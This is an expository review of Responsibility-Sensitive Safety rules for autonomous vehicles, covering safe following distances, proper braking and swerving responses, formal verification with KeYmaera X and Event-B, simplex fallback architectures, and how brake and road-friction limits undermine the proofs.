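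The ego vehicle must therefore stop its sideways movement. After that, its duties to the cars on its left and right forbid it to move toward either one. It can meet both duties by keeping its lateral position, which is how the 2018 version resolves the case. If both neighbours also respond properly, at least the margin μ remains on each side. If either does not, it may hit the ego vehicle, which has still done what RSS requires.

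If the ego vehicle is drifting to the right between two cars, it must slow that drift to protect the car on its right. This doesn't endanger the car on its left, because the ego vehicle keeps moving away from that car until the drift stops. But the 2017 definition, taken literally, contradicts this by requiring the right-hand car of any pair to accelerate to the right until its lateral speed reaches zero. Relative to the car on its left, the ego vehicle is the right-hand car, so it would have to speed up towards the car on its right. The definition makes sense only as a duty to stop moving towards the other car.

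Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues end their induction proof by noting that a car in danger from several others can always meet its duties by braking both lengthwise and sideways. This satisfies every duty on the list if the lengthwise braking is between 4 and 8 m/s². It is enough for an oncoming car, because the ego vehicle only has to brake at a gentler rate when it is in its own lane. It is also enough at a junction where the ego vehicle has priority, since a car allowed to drive on as normal is also allowed to brake. In a car park, the car brakes along the arc it is already on. Duties can still conflict where routes of different shapes overlap, and the 2018 version resolves those cases separately.

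This argument does not depend on how well the other drivers behave. Even if everyone around it is drunk, the ego vehicle can brake at 5 m/s² and hold its line. This is the main difference between the proper response and "never collide", because other drivers' behaviour affects whether there is a crash but not whether the ego vehicle can comply.

### When everybody complies

Two cars can collide only after entering a dangerous situation. If they began at a safe distance, there is a threshold, the moment when the situation becomes dangerous, and they will not collide if both respond properly from then on. So in every collision in plain view, at least one party failed to respond properly, and if everybody responds properly there are no collisions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this "utopia". "Everybody" includes pedestrians, so even toddlers would have to keep within limits on how suddenly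 they start running and change direction.

Hidden road users complicate the proof, because a collision that follows from a false assumption about them may be nobody's fault. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore prove that these assumptions are true when everybody complies. They start with short distances and extend the result to longer ones. Two road users 10 cm apart must be able to see each other, so they respond properly to each other. Next, suppose that all road users closer together than some distance $d$ behave as if nothing were hidden, but that two cars exactly $d$ apart do not. A third road user must be blocking the view between them. He is closer than $d$ to each car, so he responds properly to both. Each car's assumption that he is behaving properly is therefore correct, and a car that acts on it behaves as it would if it could see past him. The two cars thus respond properly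 to each other, which contradicts the supposition.

The published proof covers only views blocked by another road user, although the paper's first example of a blocked view is a building. The conclusion probably holds for buildings too. The ego vehicle assumes that a car behind the building is going no faster than a set speed, and a compliant driver who might be hidden keeps to that speed, so the assumption is true here too.

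Full compliance is a long way off, but the result also holds for each pair of compliant cars when nothing is hidden from view. They will not collide with each other even if a third driver is reckless, unless that driver knocks one into the other. The benefit grows slowly at first. If half of all cars comply and they mix at random, only a quarter of encounters are between two compliant cars.

### A duty to escape, if there is an escape

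In all other encounters, the ego vehicle may respond properly and still be heading for a crash. Suppose it is 34 m behind another car, both are doing 20 m/s, and the driver in front brakes at 12 m/s² instead of the 8 m/s² maximum that the model assumes. The front car stops in 16.7 m instead of 25 m. If the ego vehicle does only the minimum, speeding up for 0.3 s and then braking at 4 m/s², it hits the front car at about 29 km/h. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that their proof fails when the front car brakes this hard. But the ego vehicle could have avoided the crash by braking at 5 m/s², which is well within its permitted range.

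The fifth informal rule, which covers this case, is that you must avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another one. The 2018 version limits this duty to "legal" evasive manoeuvres, which may not break the car's duties to other road users or involve braking harder than $a_{\max,\text{brake}}$. In the example, braking at 5 m/s² is legal, so the ego vehicle must do it and would be partly responsible for the crash if it did not.

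Without the word "if", this rule would bring back the impossible demand for absolute safety. With it, the rule can never leave the car without a permitted action. Let $A$ be the set of actions that satisfy the basic proper response towards every neighbour, which always contains at least braking both ways. Let $L$ be the set of legal escapes. With the fifth rule added, the car must choose its action from

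$$\begin{cases} L & \text{if } L \text{ is not empty,} \\ A & \text{if } L \text{ is empty.} \end{cases}$$

Neither line can leave the car without a compliant response. The fifth rule requires an escape only if one exists, so the car meets the rule trivially when there is none. This can happen when the car ahead swerves at the last moment to avoid a stopped vehicle and another car is blocking the next lane. A legal escape also respects everyone else's safe distances, so the induction still holds for the other neighbouring cars.

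The limit on braking can even cause a collision that harder braking would avoid. Suppose a car pulls out of a side road and stops across the lane, 23 m in front of an ego vehicle travelling at 20 m/s with another car close behind it. Ignoring response time, the ego vehicle would have to brake at 8.7 m/s² to stop in time. Many cars can do that on a dry road, but the driver behind has allowed for no more than 8 m/s², so braking that hard is not a legal escape. The ego vehicle therefore brakes at 8 m/s² and hits the stopped car at about 20 km/h.

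The rules are less clear about what the car should do when the road behind is empty. The proper response limits braking only while a car is dangerously close behind. But the policy in the 2017 theorem never brakes harder than $a_{\max,\text{brake}}$, and in their discussion of hidden road users, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues repeat that a car should never exceed that limit. If the limit applies only when a car is dangerously close behind, the ego vehicle may brake fully when nobody is there. The fifth rule does not require it to, though a sensible designer would make it do so.

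The fifth rule is also less simple to check than the rest of RSS. To decide whether an escape exists, the car has to predict what the misbehaving driver will do next, and it can't rely on the worst-case limits because he has already broken them. It then has to search for a manoeuvre that avoids him without endangering anyone else. The car can check the basic proper response from speeds, positions and the time the danger began, but its judgement of whether it "can" avoid a crash depends on how accurate its prediction is.

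### What the proof assumes

The induction holds only if the car starts in a safe situation. A car pulling out of a parking space does, because it begins at a standstill, but a system that takes over from a human driver at speed may not. If the driver has been following another car at 20 m/s with a gap of only 10 m, the situation was dangerous before the system took control. The system can brake at once, but if the car in front brakes hard, braking at 4 m/s² will not prevent a crash.

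The car must also be able to carry out the proper response, which means braking at $a_{\min,\text{brake}}$ or harder within the response time, on whatever surface it is on. The definition also requires the car to brake laterally at a constant rate and then have no lateral speed from one instant to the next, which no car can do exactly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues answer that only the total lateral distance matters, so a real car can brake harder at first and straighten out more gently, as long as it drifts no further than the formula allows.

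A car can respond only to dangers it has recognised. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call it a "miss" when the sensing system classifies a dangerous situation as safe, and a "ghost" when it makes the opposite error. A miss breaks the induction because the ego vehicle passes the threshold without responding. A ghost is harmless within the model because a compliant driver behind will stop in time if the car brakes at up to 8 m/s². Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues still count a ghost as dangerous when the car brakes hard at high speed with somebody behind it, presumably because they do not expect every driver behind to comply.

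Finally, the rules have to cover every scene that the car gets into. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave hidden road users and car parks out of their 2017 induction proof, and call the extension to them "tedious but straightforward". Hasuo is more cautious. In his account each rule belongs to one driving scenario, such as following a car in a single lane, and somebody has to prove each rule separately. He expects a complete list to take enormous effort, because the proof is not trivial even for two cars in one lane and the number of scenarios is huge. If the list has a gap, there will be moments when no safety condition applies and no proper response is under way, and the theorem is silent about those moments. He does point out that a rule, once proved, stays proved, so the list can only grow. (These are proofs on paper, and he warns of human error in them, which is one reason for interest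 in machine-checked proofs.)

The two accounts also handle crowded scenes differently. For Hasuo, a car complies if it satisfies at least one rule on the list at each moment. This is enough only because each rule must by itself prevent every collision in its scenario. His rule for following a car does this for a road with two cars. A scene with a third car needs its own rule, and whoever writes it must ensure that the car can meet its duties to both neighbours at once. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues instead impose a separate duty for each neighbour and rely on braking to satisfy them all. Their method needs far fewer rules, but it depends on braking always being an acceptable response.

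### Swerving instead of braking

Braking is often a poor response at high speed. *Universally Safe Swerve Manoeuvres for Autonomous Driving* (De Iaco, Smith and Czarnecki, 2020) extends RSS so that a car may respond to danger by swerving into a free lane or onto the shoulder. The fifth rule calls for a swerve only after somebody else has misbehaved. Here, swerving is one of the car's planned responses, so the car may follow more closely. In Hasuo's terms, having more proper responses means that a weaker safety condition is enough.

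Above some speed, a car needs less distance to swerve than to stop, because the swerving distance grows in proportion to speed and the stopping distance grows with its square. In a rough calculation, moving 2 m sideways at a lateral acceleration of 2 m/s² takes about 1.4 s at any speed. In that time a car covers 14 m at 10 m/s and 42 m at 30 m/s. Braking to a stop at 2 m/s² takes 25 m and 225 m from those speeds.

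De Iaco and colleagues calculate the swerve distance more carefully than RSS, which treats a car as a point that can accelerate in any direction, including straight sideways. Their model has a front and a rear wheel, and the car has to steer to move sideways, with its corners swinging out as it turns. Their swerve consists of two circular arcs at constant speed, first towards the new lane and then back to straight. No exact formula exists for the best possible swerve, but any distance long enough for this one is also long enough for the best one. Under the same comfort limits, their swerve distances differed by 0.7 to 7.7 per cent from those in a more detailed simulation that includes tyre grip.

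Once drivers may swerve, the ego vehicle must watch more than the car in front. In ordinary RSS, it may assume that a leader that kept its distance can stop behind whatever is ahead. But a leader that relies on swerving may be too close to stop, and when it swerves out of the lane, the ego vehicle faces the car that the leader was avoiding. The ego vehicle may also swerve because its leader brakes, only to find that the car two ahead has just swerved into the same lane.

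The safe distance therefore depends on three speeds: $v_1$ for the ego vehicle, $v_2$ for the car in front and $v_3$ for the car in front of that. Write $\text{SB}_\rho(v, w)$ for the distance that a car at speed $v$ needs in order to swerve around a braking car at speed $w$, given a response time ρ. In the same way, BS stands for braking behind a swerving car, and SS and BB for the cases where both cars do the same thing. The leader must already be keeping a gap of at least $g = \text{SB}_\rho(v_2, v_3)$ to the car ahead of him. The gap required of the ego vehicle is the largest of four quantities:

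$$\max\{\, \text{SB}_\rho(v_1, v_2),\;\; \text{BS}_\rho(v_1, v_2),\;\; \text{SS}_{2\rho}(v_1, v_3) - g,\;\; \text{BB}_{2\rho}(v_1, v_3) - g \,\}$$

The printed formula lists the BS distance twice and omits the ego vehicle's SB distance, but the proof uses both. These two distances protect the ego vehicle from its leader, while the SS and BB distances protect it from the car two ahead. The SS and BB distances allow twice the response time because the danger reaches the ego vehicle only after its leader has reacted. The formula subtracts $g$ from them because that much road already lies between the leader and the car ahead of it.

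De Iaco and colleagues sketch a proof that nobody collides if all vehicles keep this distance. The proof is again by induction, but along a line of cars instead of forward in time. The first car has enough room ahead to brake or swerve for anything, and each car further back is safe if the ones in front of it are.

For an evenly spaced queue at a single speed, they find that swerving allows shorter gaps above 8.1 m/s (29 km/h) if the minimum braking rate is 2 m/s². This threshold rises to 11.4 m/s for a rate of 3 m/s² and 14.6 m/s (53 km/h) for 4 m/s². Swerving shortens the gap by up to 42 per cent. The gap could never shrink by half in such a queue, because each car still needs its full braking distance to the car two ahead, and only two gaps lie between them.

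For their proof, De Iaco and colleagues assume that the road is straight, that no car brakes and swerves at the same time, and that a car which has moved far enough across to clear the one in front does not move back. They also assume that the lane beside the car is free, which is the assumption most likely to fail in traffic. Under ordinary RSS, the ego vehicle's ability to respond depends on its own brakes, which other drivers can't affect. A car that follows at the shorter distance also needs an empty space beside it, and another driver can pull into that space without doing anything wrong. The ego vehicle is then too close to the car in front to rely on braking at $a_{\min,\text{brake}}$, and it has nowhere to swerve.

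## What does the reformulation make provable?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed RSS partly because they think that driving a self-driving car a long way and counting its crashes cannot show that it is safe. Fatal crashes are so rare that no test of a practical length would reveal how often a car has them. The researchers want a proof to replace most of the driving.

### How far would a test car have to drive?

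Suppose that a car has a fatal accident with probability $p$ in each hour of driving, independently of every other hour, and that $p$ is below 0.1. The probability that it drives for $1/p$ hours without a fatal accident is

$$(1-p)^{1/p} \;\ge\; e^{-2} \approx 0.135 .$$

The proof raises both sides of $1-p \ge e^{-2p}$, which holds for such small values, to the power $1/p$. The true probability is higher than this bound, and is close to $e^{-1}$, or 37 per cent, when $p$ is very small. A car that kills somebody once in a million hours on average therefore has a better than one-in-three chance of finishing a million-hour test without killing anyone. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that a test of this length can't reliably distinguish such a car from one that never has accidents.

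"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" puts the rate for human drivers in the United States at one fatal accident per million hours, or 30 million miles at an average of 30 miles per hour. It assumes society will demand that machines be a thousand times safer than people. That means one fatality in $10^9$ hours, so a test would have to cover 30 billion miles. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night would need about 114 years. Even then, a car that just missed the target would have a good chance of passing. Cutting that chance to 5 per cent would require a test three times as long.

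Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that the count of miles must restart whenever the engineers change a line of the planning software, because the change may have introduced a new failure. This is true if one treats the software as a black box. Engineers who could show that a change affects only parking could presumably keep the motorway miles. But showing this would take an argument about how the software works, which is the kind RSS is supposed to supply.

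"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" also rejects several shortcuts for showing that a car is safe. Some companies count disengagements, when a safety driver has to take over. These are more frequent than crashes, but a company can keep the number low by testing on empty roads, and near misses may not predict the rare, difficult accidents. Others test their cars on a list of scenarios, but a car can pass because its designers have tuned it to the list.

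A computer can drive billions of virtual miles, but a simulator that is accurate for one driving policy may be wrong for the next. Suppose a simulator predicts the current policy's accident rate almost perfectly. Engineers then install a new policy that, on very rare occasions, does something so odd that human drivers misjudge it and crash. Nobody has seen people react to this behaviour, so the simulator probably doesn't model their reaction, and the new policy passes the simulated test.

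RSS removes this burden for the driving policy only. Perception still needs data, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that about $10^5$ hours would be enough, or 3 million miles at the same speed. Engineers can reuse these recordings after changing the software, because a pedestrian in a recording is there whatever the new software does. They can't test a driving policy this way, because recorded drivers don't react to it.

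A proof that a car complies with RSS also covers less than a 30-billion-mile test, which would count every fatal accident, including those that other people cause. The proof covers only accidents that the car itself would cause, and it doesn't show how often other drivers exceed the limits that the model assumes.

### Rules that work as a contract

In Hasuo's account of such a proof, an RSS rule is a pair $(C, P)$, where $C$ is a condition that a computer can check from present positions and speeds, and $P$ is a proper response. For a car following another, $C$ requires a safe gap and $P$ is the braking described earlier.

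Whoever writes a rule must show that it is safe and responsible. A rule is safe if a car that begins $P$ while $C$ is true does not collide with anything. It is responsible if a car carrying out $P$ follows the five informal principles and other drivers can rely on it.

Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning. They prove that each part of a system meets its guarantee if the other parts meet theirs, and then combine the proofs. Each driver in RSS relies on all the others, but this circularity is harmless because a driver can keep to the limits on braking and steering whatever the others do. Hasuo acknowledges that only the safety half is a theorem. The argument for responsibility remains informal, since principles such as "don't cut in recklessly" have no exact general definition.

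Given a list of safe rules $(C_1, P_1), \dots, (C_n, P_n)$, Hasuo defines a trajectory as compliant if at every moment at least one of these is true:

- some condition $C_i$ holds;
- the car is carrying out some response $P_i$, which it began while $C_i$ held.

The theorem is that a compliant trajectory has no collisions. The proof is short. If $C_i$ holds now, the car could begin $P_i$ now without ever colliding, so it is not colliding now. If the car is already carrying out $P_i$, it cannot collide, because that rule is safe. The hard part is proving that each rule is safe and making the car comply.

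*Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (Haydon, Bondu and colleagues, 2023) shows the gain most clearly. It divides the claim that there will be no collision into a lemma, that there is none if all vehicles comply with the rules, and an assumption, that all vehicles do comply. The inner workings of any particular car matter only to the assumption, so a mathematician can prove the lemma for every make of car at once, without modelling any car's neural network.

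Haydon and colleagues call the assumption realistic because companies can build compliance into their cars and the law can impose mild rules on everyone else. Hasuo, a co-author, had earlier been less hopeful about human drivers, but engineers can at least help make the assumption true for the ego vehicle.

### A policy that nobody has to verify

A modern driving policy may contain numerical optimisation and machine learning, which makes it very hard to prove that it always complies with RSS. Hasuo addresses this with the simplex architecture, a control software design from the 1990s. The advanced controller is the driving policy, which aims at comfort and progress as well as safety. The baseline controller is a much simpler program that carries out proper responses. A decision module monitors the RSS conditions and switches between the two controllers.

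Suppose the ego vehicle is following another car, both at 20 m/s. While the gap is well above 34 m, the policy can take any action. When the gap is about to fall below 34 m, the decision module gives control to the baseline controller, which brakes. Once the gap is safe again, the policy can resume. The proof depends only on the decision module and the baseline controller, which are both simple, so the policy can be a black box.

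Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, prove that this works. They extend Floyd-Hoare logic, a classic method for proving that programs are correct. Their statements have the form

$$A : [P]\; \alpha\; [Q] : G ,$$

where $\alpha$ is a program that describes both the controller and the motion of the cars. The statement means that if $P$ is true at the start and the assumption $A$ holds throughout, then $G$ also holds throughout and $Q$ is true at the end. For a proper response, $P$ is the RSS condition and $G$ is the absence of collisions.

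The safety proof requires no assumptions about what the driving policy does. The whole system is safe if there is no collision while the decision module leaves the policy in control, and if the fallback's own condition is true when the module interrupts the policy.

Eberhart and colleagues also consider a system that switches back and forth for ever. This need not cause a collision, but the car might never finish its manoeuvre. They show that a limit on the number of switches, or a timer, prevents endless switching. In their example, the module also requires a larger margin to return control to the policy than to take it away.

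A real decision module checks the road at intervals, so it has to act early. Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa (2024), in *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement*, work out how early. For example, a car driving along the hard shoulder at 15 m/s needs 28.1 m to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s². If the module waited until the car was exactly 28.1 m from the place where it has to stop, the policy could accelerate before the next check and make it impossible to stop in time.

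Kobayashi and colleagues therefore have the module calculate two cycles ahead, assuming the policy accelerates as hard as it can. One cycle covers the action the policy is about to take. The other ensures that the fallback can still succeed if it takes over at the next check. With a cycle of 0.1 s and a maximum acceleration of 2 m/s², for example, the car could travel 3.0 m in two cycles and reach 15.4 m/s, from which it needs 29.6 m to stop. The module must therefore switch to the fallback when less than 32.7 m remains.

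Event-B is a method in which an engineer starts with an abstract model and adds detail in steps, proving each time that the new version respects the old one. Kobayashi and colleagues' first version describes only how the car's position and speed may change. The second adds the policy, the fallback and the switching, and the third adds the timing of the fallback's manoeuvres. They arrived at the two-cycle rule while trying to prove that the second version respected the first.

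### What has a computer checked?

Hasuo reports that Roohi and colleagues investigated in 2018 how to mechanise the pen-and-paper proofs of RSS and argued that no existing automatic verification tool suited the problem. Kobayashi and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that RSS is difficult to verify with "one button" tools. Hasuo recommends theorem provers that a person can guide, such as KeYmaera X.

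Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, used KeYmaera X to prove the lengthwise safe distances correct. KeYmaera X is a program for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with a computer's discrete decisions. Their model is a loop. In each round, two cars in one lane may choose any acceleration within the limits if the gap is safe, and must carry out the proper response if it is not. They then move for any time up to ρ.

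The loop can run any number of times, so the proof needs an invariant, which is a statement that is true at the start and that no round can make false. Let $x_r$ and $x_f$ be the positions of the rear and front cars, ignoring their lengths. The invariant is

$$x_r \le x_f \quad \text{and} \quad x_r + \frac{v_r^2}{2a_{\min,\text{brake}}} \;\le\; x_f + \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\max,\text{brake}}} .$$

The condition is that the rear car is behind the front car and would still be behind it if the rear car braked gently to a stop and the front car braked as hard as the model allows. With both cars at 20 m/s and the example values from earlier, this requires a gap of 25 m. The safe distance is 34 m, and the other 9 m is the most margin the cars can lose in one response time. Once the gap is unsafe, the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² or harder and the front car at no more than 8 m/s², so the rear car's stopping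 point can't move forward and the front car's can't move back.

An algorithm exists that decides every statement of this kind about real numbers, so a computer could in principle have finished the proof alone, but it would have taken far too long. Strauss and Mitsch had to divide the hardest part into smaller statements by comparing the terms of the safe-distance formula, one at a time, with the equations of motion.

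They report no error in the RSS distances. They also prove that both distances are as short as possible. With any smaller gap, some behaviour within the limits leads to a collision. Safely shortening the gap therefore requires changing the assumptions or the response, as De Iaco and colleagues do when they let the car swerve.

The proof covers two cars on a single line, driving the same way or towards each other. In the oncoming case both cars must brake at the same minimum rate, whereas full RSS lets the car in its own lane brake more gently. Strauss and Mitsch leave the rules for sideways movement to future work. A car must stop before it can reverse, which lets them treat the two directions of travel separately, but a car drifting left can start drifting right without pausing. Their equations of motion also leave out tyre friction, and including it would make the proof considerably harder.

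The published text contains some slips. The safe-distance formula lacks the factor ρ² in its acceleration term, and the proper response is missing a minus sign, so taken literally it would require the front car to speed up sharply. The explanation in the appendix has the correct sign, so the omission is probably a printing error. But a theorem prover checks only the formulas that someone types into it, so anyone relying on the theorem needs to check that those formulas are right.

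Strauss and Mitsch also translate a controller into Python in a way that provably preserves safety, provided that the computer's rounded numbers behave like exact ones. They also use their model to generate a monitor that raises an alarm whenever a car does something the model does not allow. In simulation, they tested the monitor on a faulty controller that kept accelerating for one time step too long. The monitor raised the alarm at that step, when the proper response would still have prevented the crash. If two simulated cars collided without an earlier alarm, the fault would lie in the model.

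### Getting somewhere as well as not crashing

A car can obey every rule about safe distances and still fail to reach its destination. Suppose that in an emergency it has to stop at a particular place on the hard shoulder, two lanes away. If it considers only the gap to the car in front, it may remain stuck in its lane until it has passed that place. Hasuo, Eberhart and colleagues therefore developed goal-aware RSS, in which a proper response must both avoid collisions and achieve a goal.

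They divide the manoeuvre into four steps, which Kobayashi and colleagues set out in detail: getting ready to merge, moving into the middle lane, moving onto the shoulder and stopping. They then work out the conditions each step needs, starting from the last. Before the last step, the ego vehicle must have at least $v^2/2a_{\min,\text{brake}}$ of road left, or 28 m at 15 m/s. This becomes part of the goal of the lane change before it, which also requires the ego vehicle to be a safe distance behind the car ahead in the middle lane and going no faster than that car. Repeating this for the first two steps gives a condition that the ego vehicle can check before it begins, and that guarantees that it will manoeuvre safely and stop in the right place.

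Goal-aware RSS needs a much stronger assumption about other drivers than ordinary RSS does. Ordinary RSS lets the car in front brake at any rate up to a limit, but goal-aware RSS assumes that the other cars hold a constant speed. In an emergency on a busy road, another driver is likely to brake and violate that assumption.

Eberhart and colleagues add a second fallback to deal with this. If the other cars hold their speed, goal-aware RSS takes the ego vehicle to its stopping place. If one of them changes speed, ordinary RSS takes over and keeps the ego vehicle from hitting anything in front, although it may miss its stopping place. This part of the proof assumes that no other car hits the ego vehicle from behind.

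They tested the combination in simulation with a research prototype of a planner from Mazda. There were no collisions, and the ego vehicle reached the shoulder in every run in which the other cars did not brake. In one of the harder runs, the ego vehicle was speeding up to merge in front of a car in the next lane when another car in that lane braked for half a second. The system fell back to ordinary RSS and slowed down, then resumed and completed the plan. In another run, the other car braked for two seconds, and the ego vehicle merged behind the car it had planned to merge in front of.

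Kobayashi and colleagues keep the assumption of constant speeds in their Event-B models and leave out sensing errors. Their software generated the statements to prove, but its automatic provers were not strong enough for models with real numbers, so they had to prove every statement by hand within the program. Eberhart and colleagues write that controllers backed by logical proofs "never go wrong", but this is true only while the proofs' assumptions hold. They include a second fallback because one of those assumptions often fails.

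### A turn across oncoming traffic

Junctions are harder because braking is not always safe there. A car turning across the path of an oncoming car may stop directly in front of it. Haydon and colleagues examine this case for a country that drives on the left, so the self-driving car is turning right. They ask from which positions and speeds it can brake as hard as possible without a collision.

The researchers described each car's position, speed and reaction time in separate small models. They wrote a program that combines these models and works backwards from the states to avoid, in which both cars are in the crossing area at once. The oncoming driver may brake, accelerate or hold her speed until she sees the ego vehicle in the crossing area. After a response time of 0.3 s, she has to brake. With a few simple hints from the researchers, the program found a condition that guarantees safety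 in a couple of minutes.

To test the condition, they simulated 2,916 combinations of starting positions and speeds, each with eight different oncoming drivers. The results were:

| | No collision with any of the eight drivers | Collision with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Condition true at the start | 2,296 | 0 |
| Condition false at the start | 62 | 558 |

The zero was expected, since the simulated drivers obey the same assumptions as the proof. The condition also seems not much stricter than necessary, since it forbids only 62 starts that turned out safe, against 558 that it is right to forbid. Some of the 62 may be dangerous too, because each simulated driver kept the same acceleration until she had to brake, and a driver who varied it might have hit the ego vehicle.

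The result covers only two cars and one response, braking. A starting state that is unsafe for braking may be safe for accelerating out of the junction, but that would need a separate condition. The work is still necessary, because a rule for one kind of road can fail on another. Haydon and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Karimi and Duggirala found that the CARLA driving simulator's autopilot behaved dangerously at a junction, even though a published library of RSS rules was supervising it. Haydon and colleagues attribute this to the library essentially using the rule for following a car in a single lane.

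### Are the rules themselves acceptable?

All these proofs take the RSS rules as given and address whether they prevent collisions. In *Algorithmic Ethics*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) use deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, to study what else follows from the rules. The logics that engineers normally use for verification can express that something will always be true, but a duty can be broken. "The car will necessarily change lanes" implies that the car changes lanes, whereas "the car ought to change lanes" does not.

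In this version of deontic logic, the possible futures form a branching tree, and each future has a value. One action is better than another if its futures are at least as good whatever other road users do, and better in some cases. An action is optimal if none is better. The car ought to ensure something if every optimal action guarantees it.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas write part of RSS in this logic and derive that RSS allows a car to facilitate an accident. They consider this clearly undesirable and conclude that the rules need refining. Their result is consistent with the collision proofs, which show that the ego vehicle does not crash if everyone complies. A car could, for instance, help cause a crash between other road users without colliding itself.

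### What nobody has proved

Hasuo's theorem requires a list of rules that covers every moment of a drive. The published proofs cover only a small part of such a list. Strauss and Mitsch cover two cars on a line, Haydon and colleagues cover two cars at one kind of junction, and the goal-aware work covers three other cars in one manoeuvre. None of these studies contains a machine-checked version of the argument that a car's duties to all its neighbours are compatible.

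The studies also leave open whether a learned driving policy complies with the rules by itself. The simplex architecture makes the policy's behaviour irrelevant, but only in scenes where a rule applies. In other scenes, Hasuo suggests letting the policy do its best. This is a sensible use of an incomplete list of rules, since the car is at least protected in the scenes they cover. But in the remaining scenes, the main evidence about the policy is its performance so far, so the calculation that led to 30 billion miles applies again.

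## What happens when brakes, roads or sensors fall short of the model?

The proof that a compliant response always exists assumes that the car can always brake at the rate $a_{\min,\text{brake}}$. The car may fall short of that rate when its brakes overheat, its tyres are worn or the road is icy. The proof also assumes that the measured gap and speeds are correct, but sensors sometimes misjudge a distance or miss a car.

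### A follower with weak brakes

Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, and the ego vehicle follows the other at 34 m, the gap that the safe-distance formula requires for a braking rate of 4 m/s². The ego vehicle's brakes are hot after a long descent and can slow it at only 3 m/s². The car in front then brakes at 8 m/s², which is within the assumed limit, and stops after 25 m.

The ego vehicle has 59 m of road before it reaches the stopped car. It uses 6 m during its response time, in which it may speed up to 20.6 m/s, and has 53 m left for braking. It would need 71 m, so it hits the car in front at

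$$\sqrt{20.6^2 - 2 \times 3 \times 53} \approx 10 \text{ m/s},$$

or 37 km/h. A quicker reaction would not have prevented this. Even if both cars had started braking at the same instant, the ego vehicle would have needed 67 m.

RSS required the ego vehicle to brake at 4 m/s² or harder, but it could brake at no more than 3 m/s². No action satisfied the proper response, which is the defect that RSS was meant to remove from "never collide". Under the model, the ego vehicle is still responsible for the crash because it did not respond properly. This can be defended on the grounds that it should have been following at the 52 m its brakes called for instead of 34 m, but it could have done so only if it had known how weak its brakes were.

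A small shortfall in braking can cause a surprisingly fast impact. If a car follows at exactly the safe distance and its brakes deliver a fraction $k$ of the assumed rate, it hits the stopped car ahead at $\sqrt{1-k}$ times the speed from which it started braking. The impact speed is about 23 km/h if the brakes are 10 per cent too weak, and 17 km/h if they are 5 per cent too weak.

### What determines how hard a car can brake

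In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) analyzed the physics behind the braking rates. Intel, Mobileye's owner, supported the work and employed Weast.

The grip of a tyre is at most the coefficient of friction, $f$, times the force pressing the tyre onto the road. On a level road a car can therefore brake at no more than $fg$, where $g$ is 9.8 m/s², and it needs a coefficient of at least 0.41 to reach 4 m/s². On a downhill slope at an angle θ, the car presses less firmly on the road and gravity pulls it forward, so the limit falls to

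$$g\,(f\cos\theta - \sin\theta).$$

On a surface with a friction coefficient of 0.5, for example, a car can brake at 4.9 m/s² on level ground but at only 3.9 m/s² on a 10 per cent descent. Even with perfect brakes, it cannot reach the required 4 m/s² on that descent.

Bends reduce braking too, because the tyres use some of their grip to turn the car. At 20 m/s, a bend with a radius of 100 m requires 4 m/s² of sideways acceleration. On the same surface, this leaves about 2.8 m/s² for braking.

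The condition of the ego vehicle also makes its braking uncertain. Koopman and colleagues list wet brakes, cold tyres, worn tread, high tyre pressure and interactions with electronic stability control. The car in front, by contrast, may stop faster than expected. Its owner may have fitted better brakes or stickier tyres, or its driver may press the pedal unusually hard. Most vehicles are not designed to brake harder than 1 g, but some tyre and road materials have a friction coefficient above 1, so harder braking is physically possible.

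Two cars on the same road can have different grip. In snow, the leader may brake on a cleared wheel track while the follower, slightly to one side, has its tyres on ice. A weather service can supply the average conditions over a kilometre, but each car's stopping distance depends on the strip of road under its tyres as it brakes.

Koopman and colleagues also repaired the formula for followers with better brakes than the car in front, where comparing the stopping places can miss a collision on the way. Suppose that the rear car is still faster by $\Delta v$ at the end of its response time. If both cars then keep moving until their speeds are equal, the gap shrinks by a further

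$$\frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2\,(a_{\min,\text{brake}} - a_{\max,\text{brake}})} .$$

The repaired formula adds this to the distance lost during the response time and uses the total if it is larger than the ordinary safe distance.

### One worst case for every road

The obvious remedy is to choose parameters so cautious that they hold everywhere. Koopman and colleagues calculated what this would mean for two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 s. Some of their safe distances, in metres, are:

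| Hardest braking by the car in front | Follower can brake at 0.05–0.1 g | Follower can brake at 0.3–0.4 g | Follower can brake at 0.6–1.0 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.5 g | 664 | 68 | 9 |
| 0.7–1.0 g | 695 | 100 | 41 |
| Above 1 g | 727 | 132 | 72 |

Each figure covers the worst combination of values within its ranges. The last row has no upper limit on the leader's braking, so its figure is calculated as if the leader stopped instantly.

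If a car used one set of parameters for all roads, it would have to stay 727 m behind the car in front even on a dry summer afternoon. That distance still might not prevent a crash. Koopman and colleagues imagine an icy valley in which the car in front slides down one side and up the other, then slides backwards into the car behind it at the bottom.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had allowed for different parameters on wet or icy roads. Koopman and colleagues extend this idea by dividing a vehicle's operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions it is designed for, into micro-ODDs. Each micro-ODD has tight limits on conditions such as slope and grip. Engineers can prove that a particular safe distance is enough within each one, and they can test its worst case on a track. The car then needs to work out which micro-ODD it is in.

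This keeps the gap at 41 m in ordinary conditions, but the proof now depends on the car judging the road correctly. Suppose the car mistakes a slippery road for a dry one and follows at 41 m, but can brake at only 0.3 g. If the car ahead brakes at 1 g, the following car hits it at about 67 km/h.

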